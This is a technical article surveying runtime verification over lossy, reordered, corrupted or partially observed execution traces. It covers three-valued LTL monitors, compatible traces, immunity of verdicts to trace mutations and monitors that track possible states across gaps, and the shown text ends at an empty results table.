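# Runtime Verification over Lossy, Sampled and Partially Observed Execution Traces

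## Traces, temporal requirements and what a monitor may fail to see

Runtime verification checks a system by observing it while it runs or by reading a log of the run afterwards. A program called a monitor compares the record of what the system did with a requirement about the order, and sometimes the timing, of the recorded steps. Model checking, a related method, explores every execution that a model of the system allows. A monitor checks only one execution, which takes far less computation and works even where no model exists. But its result covers only that execution, so a monitor that finds no violation has not shown that the system is correct, as Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) note in their survey *Uncertainty in runtime verification*.

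The classical theory also assumes that the monitor sees everything. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), list this among their standing assumptions. The assumption often fails in practice, and the monitor's verdict may then be wrong. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) reports that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that dropped telemetry from drones can cause spurious readings that force engineers to tune their monitors by hand.

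### Events, traces and a rule about deletions

An event is one recorded step of a system, such as a tool call, a message or a sensor reading. A trace is the sequence of events in one execution. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, defines a property as a set of traces and a specification as a text that describes such a set. The choice of events limits what a property can express, so a monitor cannot check any rule about approvals if the log does not record approval events.

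Suppose a system stores records and may delete them only after someone has approved. Each position in its traces holds one of three events, *approve*, *delete* or *other*, where *other* stands for any other step. The rule is that no *delete* may occur before the first *approve*, so one approval covers all later deletions. A realistic policy would tie each approval to a particular record, but this simple rule is enough to show how a deficient trace affects a verdict.

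Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for such rules. Its formulas hold or fail at positions of an infinite trace, because many systems, servers for instance, have no natural end. Four operators do most of the work:

- X φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds at the following one.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at position i if ψ holds at some position k ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, k.
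- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates *true* U φ.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

The formula ¬delete U approve is slightly stronger than the rule because it requires that an approval eventually arrives. A system that never deletes anything and never receives an approval would violate the formula. The "weak until" operator W, defined by φ W ψ ≡ (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, removes this requirement, so the rule is ¬delete W approve.

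### From formula to monitor

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, turn a formula into a finite-state machine that can process a trace one event at a time. They first translate the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, machines that accept an infinite trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. In each automaton, they then treat as dead ends the states from which no infinite trace is accepted. After a finite prefix, the first automaton shows whether some continuation would satisfy the formula, and the second shows whether some continuation would violate it. Finally, they make both automata deterministic, run them side by side and merge equivalent states.

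Their worked example has the same shape as the deletion rule. It says that a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising, or ¬spawn U init. With the names exchanged, the monitor has three states:

| State | Verdict | After *approve* | After *delete* | After *other* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | unknown | approved | breached | start |
| approved | satisfied | approved | approved | approved |
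| breached | violated | breached | breached | breached |

The strong and weak versions of "until" give the same machine. They differ only on an infinite trace with neither an *approve* nor a *delete*, and a finite record cannot show that neither event will ever occur.

The number of states in a monitor can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, because translating the formula into Büchi automata and then making these automata deterministic can each cause an exponential increase. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second increase in their implementation by tracking, during the run, the set of states that the nondeterministic automata could be in.

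### Three verdicts, and two reasons for "unknown"

The verdict after a finite trace u is *satisfied* if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the formula, *violated* if none does, and *unknown* otherwise. The two definite verdicts are permanent, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one. Some formulas never allow a definite verdict. For example, GF approve requires infinitely many approvals, and every finite trace has some continuations that satisfy it and others that violate it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" when no further events can lead to a definite verdict.

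After the trace *other*, *other*, the verdict on the deletion rule is unknown because it depends on a future event, the next *approve* or *delete*. Now suppose that the record starts with a gap, in which events may have occurred unobserved, and that a *delete* follows. The verdict is again unknown, but the execution has already kept or broken the rule, so waiting for later events will not settle it. Evidence about the past, such as a late message or a second log, could help.

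A bare "unknown" does not tell an operator which of these situations has arisen. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) attaches a separate completeness mark to each verdict: intact, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. The verdicts concern only the execution so far, so "unknown" always indicates a problem with the evidence. "No violation" stands only if the mark is intact; otherwise it becomes "unknown". "Violation" stands whatever the mark, because the paper considers incidents that a finite set of events can prove, and a channel that may suppress events but not forge them. The deletion rule falls outside that class. It is violated by a *delete* with no earlier *approve*, so receiving a *delete* does not prove a violation when an *approve* may be missing from the trace.

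### What a lost event does to the verdict

A monitor that treats a deficient record as complete can err in both directions:

| Original trace | Observed trace | Correct verdict | Verdict issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, delete | delete | satisfied | violated |
| delete, other | other | violated | unknown |
| delete, approve | approve | violated | satisfied |
| delete, approve | approve, delete | violated | satisfied |
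| approve, other, delete | approve, delete | satisfied | satisfied |

In the top row, the channel has lost the *approve*, and the monitor raises a false alarm. In the next row, it has lost an unapproved *delete*, and the monitor misses the violation. A later *approve* makes this worse, because the monitor then moves permanently to "satisfied". Of the two losses, only a lost approval can cause a false alarm under this rule, and only a lost deletion can hide a violation. In the fourth row, the error comes from a swap of events, without any loss. In the last row, the loss does no harm.

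Ferguson and colleagues describe such changes as mutations, relations between the trace that enters a channel and the trace that leaves it.

### Why records fall short

Taleb and colleagues surveyed the causes of deficient traces reported in the literature. Some are deliberate, such as access control or anonymisation, and others are accidental. The table pairs causes from their survey with the problems each kind of deficiency would create for the deletion rule.

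| Deficiency | A cause from the survey | Consequence for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A link fails briefly, or a developer gives a log statement the wrong severity and a filter removes it | An *approve* or *delete* vanishes |
| Reordering | Parts of a distributed system can relay only a partial order of their events | *delete*, *approve* may arrive as *approve*, *delete* |
| Corruption | A storage medium decays; a checksum reveals the damage but cannot undo it | An event occurred, but it could be any of the three |
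| Sampling | Monitoring slows the program, so a tool switches it off for short periods | Events go unrecorded during those periods |
| Imprecise time | Anonymisation shifts dates by days or months | The times no longer show whether the approval came first |
| Hidden variables | Only doctors may read the diagnosis field in a medical log | If the masked field marks approvals, *approve* looks like *other* |
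| Several partial observers | Each site of a distributed system keeps its own record | One site logs approvals and another deletions, and neither can judge alone |
| Uncertain labels | A sensor reads 20 ± 0.5 degrees and the property depends on whether the value exceeds 20 | An entry may or may not count as an *approve* |

How much harm a deficiency does depends heavily on what the monitor can determine about it. In one scenario from the survey, a media player's instrumentation may produce only a fixed number of events per time interval and replaces each further event with a placeholder. This leaves a marked gap, meaning that the monitor can determine where events are missing and how many. Consecutive event numbers give the same information after a transmission loss, and a schedule can too. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*,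 imagine a Mars rover that should receive a control message every 30 minutes, so a half-hour without one means that one message is missing. If a link without numbering goes down and comes back, the monitor can locate the gap but can't determine its length.

The worst case is unmarked loss, where nothing in the trace shows that events are missing. Kekatos and colleagues point out that an idle node and a node whose reports never arrive look the same to the verifier. Taleb and colleagues list unmarked loss for completeness but note that none of the methods they survey address it; no monitor can always recover from damage it cannot detect. In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister take up the more modest question of which verdicts stay correct despite such damage.

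### Compatible traces

One idea joins most of the methods for deficient records. The monitor should treat the observed trace o as standing for a whole set of traces, C(o), which contains every original trace that could have produced o, given what is known about the losses and the system. These are the compatible traces. The definition of the verdicts then needs only one change:

- *satisfied*, if every continuation of every trace in C(o) satisfies the formula;
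- *violated*, if every continuation of every trace in C(o) violates it;
- *unknown*, in all other cases.

If the record is perfect, C(o) contains only o, and the definition reduces to the earlier one. Bollig expresses the same idea in terms of knowledge, where a monitor can answer "true" when the property holds on all executions of the system consistent with the observation. A model of the system can thus narrow down the possible continuations as well as the possible pasts.

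Suppose exactly one event is missing and a *delete* follows the gap. The compatible traces are (*approve*, *delete*), (*delete*, *delete*) and (*other*, *delete*). Only the first satisfies the rule, so the verdict is unknown. If the monitor had received an *approve* before the gap, every completion would satisfy the rule, however long the gap was.

The set also shows which kind of "unknown" a monitor faces. If one compatible trace has already satisfied the property and another has already violated it, both verdicts are permanent, whatever events follow. The monitor can then resolve the disagreement only with information that removes traces from C(o). If C(o) turns out to be empty, the observation contradicts the assumptions about the system. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) proves that an algorithm can always detect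 this contradiction when the assumptions are expressed as timed Büchi automata, which add clocks to the machines above. Some methods also weight the compatible traces by probability, often with a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic model whose states an observer cannot see directly.

### Sound, precise and "complete"

A definite verdict is sound if it is correct for every compatible trace. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that always outputs "unknown" never gives a wrong verdict. A sound monitor is precise if it gives a definite verdict whenever the same verdict is correct for all compatible traces.

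Monitors often have to approximate C(o) because the exact set can be enormous, and they may then meet one of the two requirements but not the other. If the set is too large, the verdicts remain sound, but an added trace may disagree with the others and turn a definite verdict into "unknown". If the set is too small, it may omit the trace that really occurred, and the verdict can be wrong. False assumptions can also exclude the real trace, so a monitor that assumes at most one lost event offers no guarantee once two are missing.

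Many papers speak of "complete" monitors, and the word has no settled meaning:

- In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) a complete monitor detects all satisfying and all violating traces, which is possible only for trivial properties.
- *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) splits the demand in two. A violation-complete monitor rejects every violating trace; a satisfaction-complete one accepts every satisfying trace.
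- For *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) a sound and complete monitor answers as soon as the specification has the same truth value on every extension of the monitor's current knowledge. This is close to precision.
- *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) has "almost complete" monitors, which can always eventually reach the verdict of an ideal monitor.
- Taleb and colleagues use the word loosely for a monitor that returns a conclusive verdict whenever it processes an event. By that standard even the three-state monitor above is incomplete, since it answers "unknown" after a first *other* that it saw perfectly well.

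A claim of completeness therefore says little until one knows which definition is behind it.

### When only the order is missing

In a distributed system, the order of events may be unclear even if every event reaches the monitor. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines a "happened before" relation that does not rely on the system's clocks. Event a happened before event b if both belong to the same process and a came first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. This relation is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events, called concurrent, unordered. A linearisation is a total order of all the events that preserves the partial order.

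One service may record the *approve* and another may carry out the *delete*. If the approval service sends a message after recording the *approve*, and the storage service deletes only after receiving it, the *approve* must come before the *delete* and the rule holds. If no message passes between the services, the two events are concurrent. The record is then compatible with two linearisations, one that satisfies the rule and one that violates it, so the sound verdict is "unknown".

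Lamport also showed how to impose a total order on events with logical clocks, which are counters that do not measure real time, as the mathematics magazine Plus explains. This order is useful for coordination, but it is only one possible linearisation, and the order it gives concurrent events is not evidence of which came first. A monitor that reads only this order will report "satisfied" or "violated" for the two services depending on the counter values.

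## Which verdicts survive lost, reordered or corrupted events

An engineer may know what kind of damage to expect even when it leaves no mark in the trace, for instance that the channel sometimes drops or swaps events. Kauffman and colleagues ask whether that kind of damage could ever change the verdict on a given property. The answer depends only on the property and the kind of damage, so the engineer can work it out before the system runs.

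### Four ways to change a trace

Each mutation is a set of pairs (s, t) of finite traces, where s is the trace sent and t is the trace received. In the table, u and v are any finite traces, including the empty trace, and x and y are single events.

| Mutation | Enters as | Leaves as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | u x v | u v | *approve*, *delete* becomes *delete* |
| Corruption | u x v | u y v | *delete*, *other* becomes *approve*, *other* |
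| Stutter | u x v | u x x v | *approve* becomes *approve*, *approve* |
| Out-of-order | u x y v | u y x v | *delete*, *approve* becomes *approve*, *delete* |

Each set also contains the pairs (s, s), because the channel may leave a trace intact. One application of a mutation M changes one place, and Mᵏ stands for up to k successive applications, so a message that arrives three places late takes three swaps. Two corruptions can have the same effect as any swap, but a channel that only swaps events does far less harm than one that may overwrite them. Ferguson and colleagues prove that loss, corruption and stutter together, applied often enough, can turn any non-empty trace into any other, so the events received over such a channel carry no information about the original ones.

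### Immune properties and trustworthy verdicts

Write V(s) for the three-valued verdict on a finite trace s. Kauffman and colleagues then define:

- A property is *true-false immune* to M if V(s) = V(t) for every pair (s, t) in M.
- A verdict w is *trustworthy* for a property under M if, for every pair (s, t) in M, V(t) = w implies V(s) = w.
- A property is *monitorable over the channel* if it is monitorable over a perfect channel and true-false immune to M.

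They let the reader choose among the existing definitions of monitorability over a perfect channel. Under the classical definition, every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict.

True-false immunity is weaker than full immunity, which also covers monitors with four verdicts. These monitors split "unknown" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the trace would satisfy the formula if it ended at the current position. For example, G(a → F ¬a) ∨ F b requires a later position without a after every a, unless b occurs at some point. If a trace has two positions, with a only at the first and b at neither, the verdict is "presumably satisfied", and swapping the positions changes it to "presumably violated". Only a b can produce a definite verdict, and swapping positions never adds or removes a b, so the property is true-false immune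 to reordering but not fully immune. From here on, "immune" means true-false immune.

A verdict is trustworthy if, whenever a monitor reaches it on the received trace, the monitor would also reach it on the sent trace. The converse need not hold. A property is immune exactly when all three verdicts are trustworthy. The set C(t) of traces compatible with a received trace t contains every s with (s, t) in M, so a trustworthy definite verdict is sound, and an ordinary monitor reaches it without computing C(t).

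The next table lists, for four properties, which of the verdicts that can occur are trustworthy:

| Property | Loss | Corruption | Stutter | Out-of-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a ("eventually a") | satisfied | none | all | all |
| G ¬a ("always not a") | violated | none | all | all |
| ¬delete W approve (the deletion rule) | none | none | all | unknown |
| GF a ("always eventually a") | all | all | all | all |

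For F a, the monitor answers "satisfied" once it has received an a, and "unknown" until then. Reordering neither adds nor removes an a, so it cannot change the verdict. Loss can remove the only a, so the monitor may answer "unknown" even though the system produced one. But loss cannot create an a, so "satisfied" is still correct. Similarly, receiving an a proves that G ¬a is violated, but if the monitor receives none, the system may still have produced one.

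The deletion rule is much more fragile, since both losses and swaps can produce a wrong verdict, as the previous section showed. The verdict "unknown" does survive reordering. If the monitor still outputs "unknown", it has received neither an *approve* nor a *delete*. The original trace contains the same events in another order, so its verdict was also "unknown". According to a theorem in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, no verdict survives reordering for a property like this, but the deletion rule is a counterexample. The exception has little practical use because it no longer applies once an *approve* or a *delete* arrives.

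GF a is immune to all trace damage only because its verdict is always "unknown", even on an undamaged trace. The definition of monitorability over a channel has two conditions because immunity alone would admit monitors that never report anything.

Stutter is the mildest of the four mutations. It cannot affect LTL formulas without the operator X, since they cannot distinguish one occurrence of an event from several in a row. Formulas with X can count repeated events, so a stricter policy that requires two separate approvals before a deletion would be vulnerable, because a duplicated message could pass for the second approval. Corruption is the harshest mutation, since a property is immune to it only if every finite trace gives the same verdict.

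Kauffman and colleagues place 37.2% of the global-scope properties in a survey by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett in the same class as F a and G ¬a. These properties are immune to stutter and reordering, and one verdict on them remains trustworthy when events are lost. The deletion rule is an example of the "precedence" pattern, which Kauffman and colleagues list as immune only to stutter.

Knowing which events the channel can lose can make more verdicts trustworthy. If a protocol guarantees delivery of high-priority messages, and approvals have high priority, then "violated" is trustworthy for the deletion rule under loss, because no approval can be missing. "Satisfied" remains untrustworthy, because the channel may have dropped an unapproved *delete*. If the guarantee covers deletions but not approvals, only "satisfied" is trustworthy. If it covers both, only *other* can go missing, and the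 rule is immune to loss.

### Why one mutation is enough

A property that is immune to one application of a mutation is immune to any number of them. If (s, t) is in Mᵏ, there is a chain of traces s = s₀, s₁, …, sₖ = t in which each neighbouring pair belongs to M. Immunity to M gives V(s₀) = V(s₁) = … = V(sₖ), so s and t receive the same verdict. The converse holds because M is contained in Mᵏ. The argument also works for a single trustworthy verdict, because if t receives that verdict, so does each earlier trace in the chain, back to s.

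By this test, a channel that may drop one event in an entire run is as bad as one that may drop thousands. This is too pessimistic for many real systems. The proof applies immunity to the intermediate traces s₁, s₂ and so on, which the system might never produce. This step is valid only because the definitions count every sequence over the alphabet as a possible original trace.

Suppose instead that a system always records an approval twice in succession. If the channel loses at most one event, "violated" is trustworthy for the deletion rule, since one loss cannot remove both entries. With two losses, *approve*, *approve*, *delete* may arrive as *delete*, causing a false alarm. The number of losses matters here because the chain argument relies on the intermediate trace *approve*, *delete*, which this system cannot produce. Assumptions that rule out some traces can thus make verdicts trustworthy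 that are not trustworthy in general. Kauffman and colleagues name partial system models as a direction for future work.

### Deciding immunity on an automaton

The theorem reduces the test to single mutations, which makes an algorithm possible. Kauffman and colleagues start from the two deterministic automata of the standard three-valued monitor, one for the formula and one for its negation, and check each in turn:

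1. From every reachable state q, run the automaton on a short string and on its mutated version. Call the resulting states q₁ and q₂. If the property is immune, these two must be equivalent, so put them in one class.
2. From each such pair, follow every event of the alphabet. The two successor states must also be equivalent, so merge their classes if they are still separate, and add the new pair to the list of work.
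3. When no pairs remain, look for a class that contains both an accepting and a non-accepting state. The automaton is immune if there is none.

The three-state monitor for the deletion rule combines both automata and is small enough to check by hand, using verdicts in place of acceptance. Under loss, *approve* leads from the start state to "approved", while the empty string leaves the monitor at "start". These states have different verdicts, so the rule is not immune to loss. It is not immune to reordering either, because *approve*, *delete* leads to "approved" and *delete*, *approve* leads to "breached". Under stutter, each event leads to the same state whether it occurs once or twice, so no classes merge and the rule is immune.

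The check's running time grows as n·mˡ, multiplied by a factor that depends on the mutation, where n is the number of states, m is the number of events in the alphabet and l is the length of the shortest string the mutation can change. The length l is 1 for loss, corruption and stutter, and 2 for reordering. For these mutations the check is therefore nearly linear in the size of the automaton, but a custom mutation that acts only on long strings would make it exponentially slower. Constructing the automata from the formula takes far more computation, but monitoring the property requires that anyway.

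The procedure reports that F a is vulnerable to loss, but not that a "satisfied" verdict remains trustworthy, because an equivalence class does not record which state belongs to the original trace and which to the mutated one. Kauffman and colleagues leave a test for trustworthy verdicts under custom mutations to future work. Such a test could keep ordered pairs of states instead of classes, which for n states would raise the number of items to explore from about n to at most n².

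### The logic EDMon

Ferguson and colleagues turn these definitions into formulas of a logic, EDMon, so that results about noisy channels become statements to prove or refute within it. A formula is true or false at a point (s, σ), where s is the part of the trace already sent and σ is the infinite remainder. EDMon adds several operators to LTL, two of which matter most here:

- D A ("determines") holds if A is true whatever the remainder turns out to be, so s has already settled A.
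- [μ] A holds if A is true after every change that the mutation μ can make to s.

μ⁻ denotes the reverse of a mutation μ, leading from a received trace back to those the system may have sent. A "satisfied" verdict for A is trustworthy exactly when D A → [μ⁻] D A is valid, meaning true at every point. This implication says that if the received prefix settles A, so does every prefix that the channel could have turned into it. For "violated", the condition is the same with ¬A in place of A. Immunity also requires both implications with μ in place of μ⁻. The single-mutation theorem follows by induction, since if D A → [μ] D A is valid, then so is D A → [μ*] D A, where μ* stands for any number of applications of μ.

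The formal treatment also exposed errors in the earlier work. Kauffman and colleagues call a property *tolerant* if inserting events into a satisfying trace never makes it a violating one, and state that "satisfied" is trustworthy under loss only for tolerant properties. Ferguson and colleagues refute this with G p. A monitor never outputs "satisfied" for G p, so that verdict is vacuously trustworthy, but G p is not tolerant because inserting one event without p violates it. Tolerance is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The correction changes no practical advice.

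### Changing the monitor

If a property is not immune, one option is to keep it and build a different monitor. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) constructs a monitor for lossy streams that never raises a false alarm and catches as many violations as that constraint allows. The paper covers several types of loss and offers smaller, approximate monitors for large properties. How much such a monitor can catch depends on the loss. If any number of events may be lost without any record of the loss, the monitor can never report a violation of the deletion rule, because a lost approval may have preceded each *delete*.

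Ferguson and colleagues look for a *surrogate*, a formula whose truth on the received trace guarantees that A holds on the sent trace. A surrogate always exists, because a formula that is never true qualifies. The weakest surrogate is the most useful because it lets the monitor react in the most cases. EDMon can always express it, as [μ⁻] A, but existing monitoring tools cannot run EDMon formulas, so it matters in practice whether an equivalent LTL formula exists.

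Suppose that the channel corrupts at most l events and that B is a condition on a single event. To be sure that B occurred at least k times in the original trace, the monitor should wait for k + l occurrences, and no weaker condition is enough. For example, if a policy requires two approvals and one event may be corrupt, the monitor has to receive three approvals. This does not contradict the single-mutation theorem, which concerns a monitor that checks the original formula unchanged, because here the threshold rises with the number of possible corruptions.

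A second channel can help too, even if it is just as unreliable. Suppose one channel swaps at most one adjacent pair, another corrupts at most one event, and both deliver a trace that begins *approve*, *delete*. Judging by the first channel alone, the original order might have been *delete*, *approve*. Judging by the second alone, the *approve* might be a corrupted *delete*. But *delete*, *approve* differs from the received trace in two places, and the second channel can change only one, so the approval came first. Ferguson and colleagues prove more generally that if two such channels agree on the first n + 1 events, and no event could be mistaken for another, the first n are correct.

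### Late verdicts and rates of loss

Immunity to reordering guarantees a correct verdict only once every message has arrived. If a channel turns a, ¬a into ¬a, a, the monitor for F a reaches "satisfied" one event late, and Kauffman and colleagues treat the two results as the same despite the delay. That is reasonable for an end-of-day audit but may not be for an alarm. They note that some low-priority messages from the Mars Science Laboratory arrive days after transmission. While the a is in transit, the monitor's "unknown" is wrong about the events already sent, just as if the channel had lost the a.

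The definitions also don't account for how often events go missing, so a verdict is either trustworthy or not, whether the channel drops one event in a million or every second one. Under the deletion rule, an operator therefore has no trustworthy verdict, even over a link that rarely drops events.

### Irreplaceable and interchangeable events

The effect of the loss rate depends on how many events could support the same conclusion. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for mined rules, which a program infers from recorded traces. Each rule requires certain events to occur within a time window before a target event. Such a rule could require an *approve* at most 60 seconds before the *delete*. The *delete* is *irreplaceable* because without it there is nothing to match. If several approvals fall within the window, they are *interchangeable*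 because any one of them is enough.

Suppose that the channel loses each event independently with probability p. If a match has a irreplaceable events and q windows that hold m₁, …, m_q interchangeable candidates, the monitor still detects it with probability

(1 − p)ᵃ · (1 − p^m₁) · … · (1 − p^m_q).

A long rule is not necessarily fragile, because a match survives if every irreplaceable event and at least one candidate in each window arrive. At p = 0.5, a rule with one target and one candidate keeps 25% of its matches. With four candidates it keeps about 47%, close to the 50% it would keep if only targets could be lost.

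Kekatos and colleagues tested the formula on 757,932 internet packets recorded by 21 receivers on four continents. At loss rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, the rules kept about 90%, 70% and 50% of their detections. If both events of a two-event rule were irreplaceable, the expected figures would be 81%, 49% and 25%. Only the target mattered in this dataset because each window typically held dozens or hundreds of candidates for the other event. When the researchers reduced the number of candidates at 50% loss, detection stayed near 50% with a median of 12 per window, then fell to 44% with four and 35% with one.

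The formula applies only when the candidate sets do not overlap and any choice of one candidate per window forms a valid match. In a chain where each second event fits only one particular first event, the measured detection rate at p = 0.5 was 21.9%, while the formula gives 28.1%. Losses must also be independent, because a burst that removes a stretch of the trace can remove all the interchangeable events at once, and redundancy then offers little protection.

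The same reasoning gives error probabilities for the deletion rule, whose verdicts the trustworthiness criterion can only reject. If m approvals precede the only *delete*, a false alarm requires that the *delete* arrives and every approval is lost, which has probability (1 − p)·pᵐ. At 1% loss, that is about 1% for one approval and one in a million for three. If the only *delete* is unapproved, the monitor misses the violation whenever that event is lost, which has probability p.

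Reordering affects these timed rules but not F a or G ¬a. If the monitor uses arrival times, a delay can move an event into the wrong window and create a false match. Kekatos and colleagues built a synthetic trace in which every candidate lay just outside its window, so the correct number of matches was zero. Random shifts of up to about the length of the window produced false matches for 24.8% of the targets. Much larger shifts produced almost none, because they scattered the events too widely to match. A monitor can avoid the problem by sorting events by trusted source timestamps before it evaluates the rule, but this requires buffering and synchronised clocks, and it delays verdicts.

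## Monitoring across gaps by considering every possible completion

If the trace shows where events are missing, the monitor can account for the gap. *A Multi-Trace Model for Runtime Enforcement and Verification Under Uncertainty* (Taleb, 2024) describes three ways to treat missing events: ignore them, estimate how likely each possible event was, or consider every event that could fill the gap. Considering every completion gives sound verdicts without probabilities, but it seems to require a lot of computation. The deletion rule has three events, so a gap of ten events has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 completions.

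The monitor only has to track which states the possible completions lead to, without listing the completions themselves. This is enough because its verdict depends only on its current state, and the monitor for the deletion rule has just three states.

### Tracking the possible states

The algorithm works on any deterministic monitor:

1. Start with a set that contains only the initial state.
2. When an event arrives, replace each state in the set with its successor under that event.
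3. For each missing event, replace each state with all its successors, one for every event in the alphabet.
4. Answer "satisfied" or "violated" if every state in the set has that verdict, and "unknown" otherwise.

For the deletion rule, two short records give different results:

| Record | Set after the first entry | Set after the second entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap of one event, *delete* | start, approved, breached | approved, breached | unknown |
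| *delete*, gap of one event | breached | breached | violated |

In the first record, the gap widens the set of possible states to all three. The *delete* then moves "start" to "breached", which leaves only the two permanent states, and the monitor can never rule out either one. In the second record, the violation comes before the gap, and nothing in the gap can undo it.

Other rules allow the monitor to recover. Kushwaha and colleagues use a rule for Java programs that forbids fetching the next element of a collection if the collection has changed since the program began iterating over it. Suppose the program creates an iterator, two events go missing, and the monitor then receives an update followed by a fetch. After the gap, the collection may be unchanged or changed, or the program may already have broken the rule. Once the update arrives, the collection has changed in every case, so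 the fetch breaks the rule if it was not already broken. The verdict is therefore "violated" whatever the two missing events were.

The set contains exactly the states that the compatible traces lead to, so the monitor is sound and precise. This assumes the gap could hold any sequence of the given length.

If a gap's length is unknown, step 3 adds every state reachable by any number of events, including zero. A search through the automaton can find these states before the run starts. The length makes no difference for the deletion rule, because a single missing event can already lead to any of the three states. It matters for a stricter rule that requires two approvals before a deletion. If exactly one event is missing before a *delete*, that rule is certainly violated, since one event cannot supply both approvals. If the gap's length is unknown, the verdict is "unknown".

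For a monitor with n states, the set needs n bits of memory, and each received event requires at most n lookups. The designer can also compute all transitions between sets in advance, which makes each step a single lookup but may require exponentially many states.

### Which rules allow recovery

*RitHM* (Joshi, 2015) and *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, 2017) present a method for checking, before the run, whether a monitor can recover from a gap. The trace must mark the gap, and the gap must eventually end, but its length can be unknown. The method applies to monitors with four verdicts: true, false and two kinds of "unknown".

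The algorithm searches for a group of at least two states that no event leads out of, so a monitor that was in the group before the gap is still in it afterwards. Certain events must also lead from every state in the group to the same state. After the gap, the monitor outputs "?" until the first such event, which determines its state. From then on, its verdicts match those on the complete trace.

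For example, the formula G(request → F response) requires that every request eventually receive a response. Its monitor has two states, "pending" and "none pending". A response always leads to "none pending", and a request without a response always leads to "pending". Either event therefore ends the uncertainty about the monitor's state, while an event that is neither a request nor a response does not.

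The deletion rule fails the test. The group cannot contain or lead to states with a definite verdict, because the gap might hide the event that decided the formula. Only "start" lacks a definite verdict, so no group exists. Joshi notes that the method generally cannot handle safety rules, which a finite trace can violate.

Of 97 common LTL patterns, 42 passed the test, and their monitors gained at most two states each. The search takes time exponential in the number of states, but it runs only once, before monitoring begins. Joshi also tested the monitors on the incomplete logs of 16,467 tasks in a Google computing cluster. For the rule that every submitted task eventually finishes, 5,575 tasks (34%) had traces that did not meet the conditions for recovery. For the rule that every task updated while pending is eventually scheduled, the monitor could handle every task.

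In a second test, a tool limited its overhead by recording a media player only part of the time. At the lowest setting it missed 96% of the events, but the final verdicts on two formulas matched those from the complete trace. The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the final verdict on such formulas depends mainly on the last few relevant events.

A state-set monitor recovers at least as early as a loss-tolerant monitor, since any event that leads the whole group to one state also reduces the set to one state. It can also recover through a combination of events, as in the Java example, where neither the update nor the fetch was enough alone. The advantage of loss-tolerant monitors is that they stay small and the designer knows in advance which events end the uncertainty.

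### Gaps that reveal something

A gap may come with partial information about its contents. Kushwaha and colleagues represent this with a loss model, a relation between sequences of original events and the symbols that replace them in the observed trace. Their examples include symbols that give:

- the number of missing events;
- how often each type of event occurred, but not in which order;
- an event's type, but not which of several objects it concerned;
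- the fact that a loop ran, in place of all the events inside it.

Another model covers silent losses, where any number of events of certain types may be missing before each received event. For each symbol, the monitor replaces every state in its set with all the states reachable from it by the event sequences the symbol could represent. Under the deletion rule, a summary such as "one *approve*, no *delete*, two *other*" always leads from "start" to "approved", while "one *approve*, one *delete*" could lead to either "approved" or "breached".

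The paper proves that this monitor reports a violation exactly when every compatible trace violates the rule, which makes it optimal. If the designer computes the transitions in advance, the monitor for a rule with n states may need up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. To save space, the designer can delete some sets and redirect their incoming transitions to larger sets. The smaller monitor still never raises a false alarm, but it may miss more violations.

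The researchers simulated 26 rules for Java libraries, none with more than five states, on random traces. At each step, recording stopped with a probability of 10% or 30%, for an average of three or six events, and the trace kept only the number of events missed. On violating traces of 5 to 10 events, the share of violations detected varied widely between rules:

| Probability of stopping | Average gap | Violations detected |
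|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 events | 60–95% |
| 30% | 6 events | 15–71% |

There were no false alarms, as the proof guarantees. The detection rates are harder to generalize to real programs, because the simulation drew events with equal probability and never dropped the events that create the monitored objects.

### Several candidates for one event

In *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, Taleb, Khoury and Hallé place a state machine, called an *access proxy*, between the system and the monitor. The proxy replaces each event with the set of events it might have been. A missing event becomes the set of all events. If a hidden field makes approvals look like other steps, the set is {*approve*, *other*}. Because the proxy has states, the set it substitutes for an event can depend on earlier events.

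Such sets are also useful when logs conflict. Ancona and colleagues merge the traces of several observers by keeping events that match in every trace and inserting a gap wherever the traces differ. If one observer recorded *approve* and another recorded *other*, and one of them must be right, the set {*approve*, *other*} preserves more information than a gap because it excludes *delete*.

The verdicts are sound if the proxy outputs one set for every original event and the set always contains the true event. The number of missing events must therefore be known.

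The monitor also counts how many completions lead to each state. If n completions lead to a state, and c of the next candidate events lead from there to a second state, the monitor adds n·c to the second state's count. For the trace "gap of one event, *delete*", one completion satisfies the deletion rule and two violate it. The resulting fractions, 1/3 and 2/3, are probabilities only if all completions are equally likely. A hidden Markov model can supply more realistic weights.

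Taleb and colleagues measured the cost on traces of 100,000 events:

| Scenario | Events per second, exact events | Events per second, with proxy | Slowdown | Increase in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
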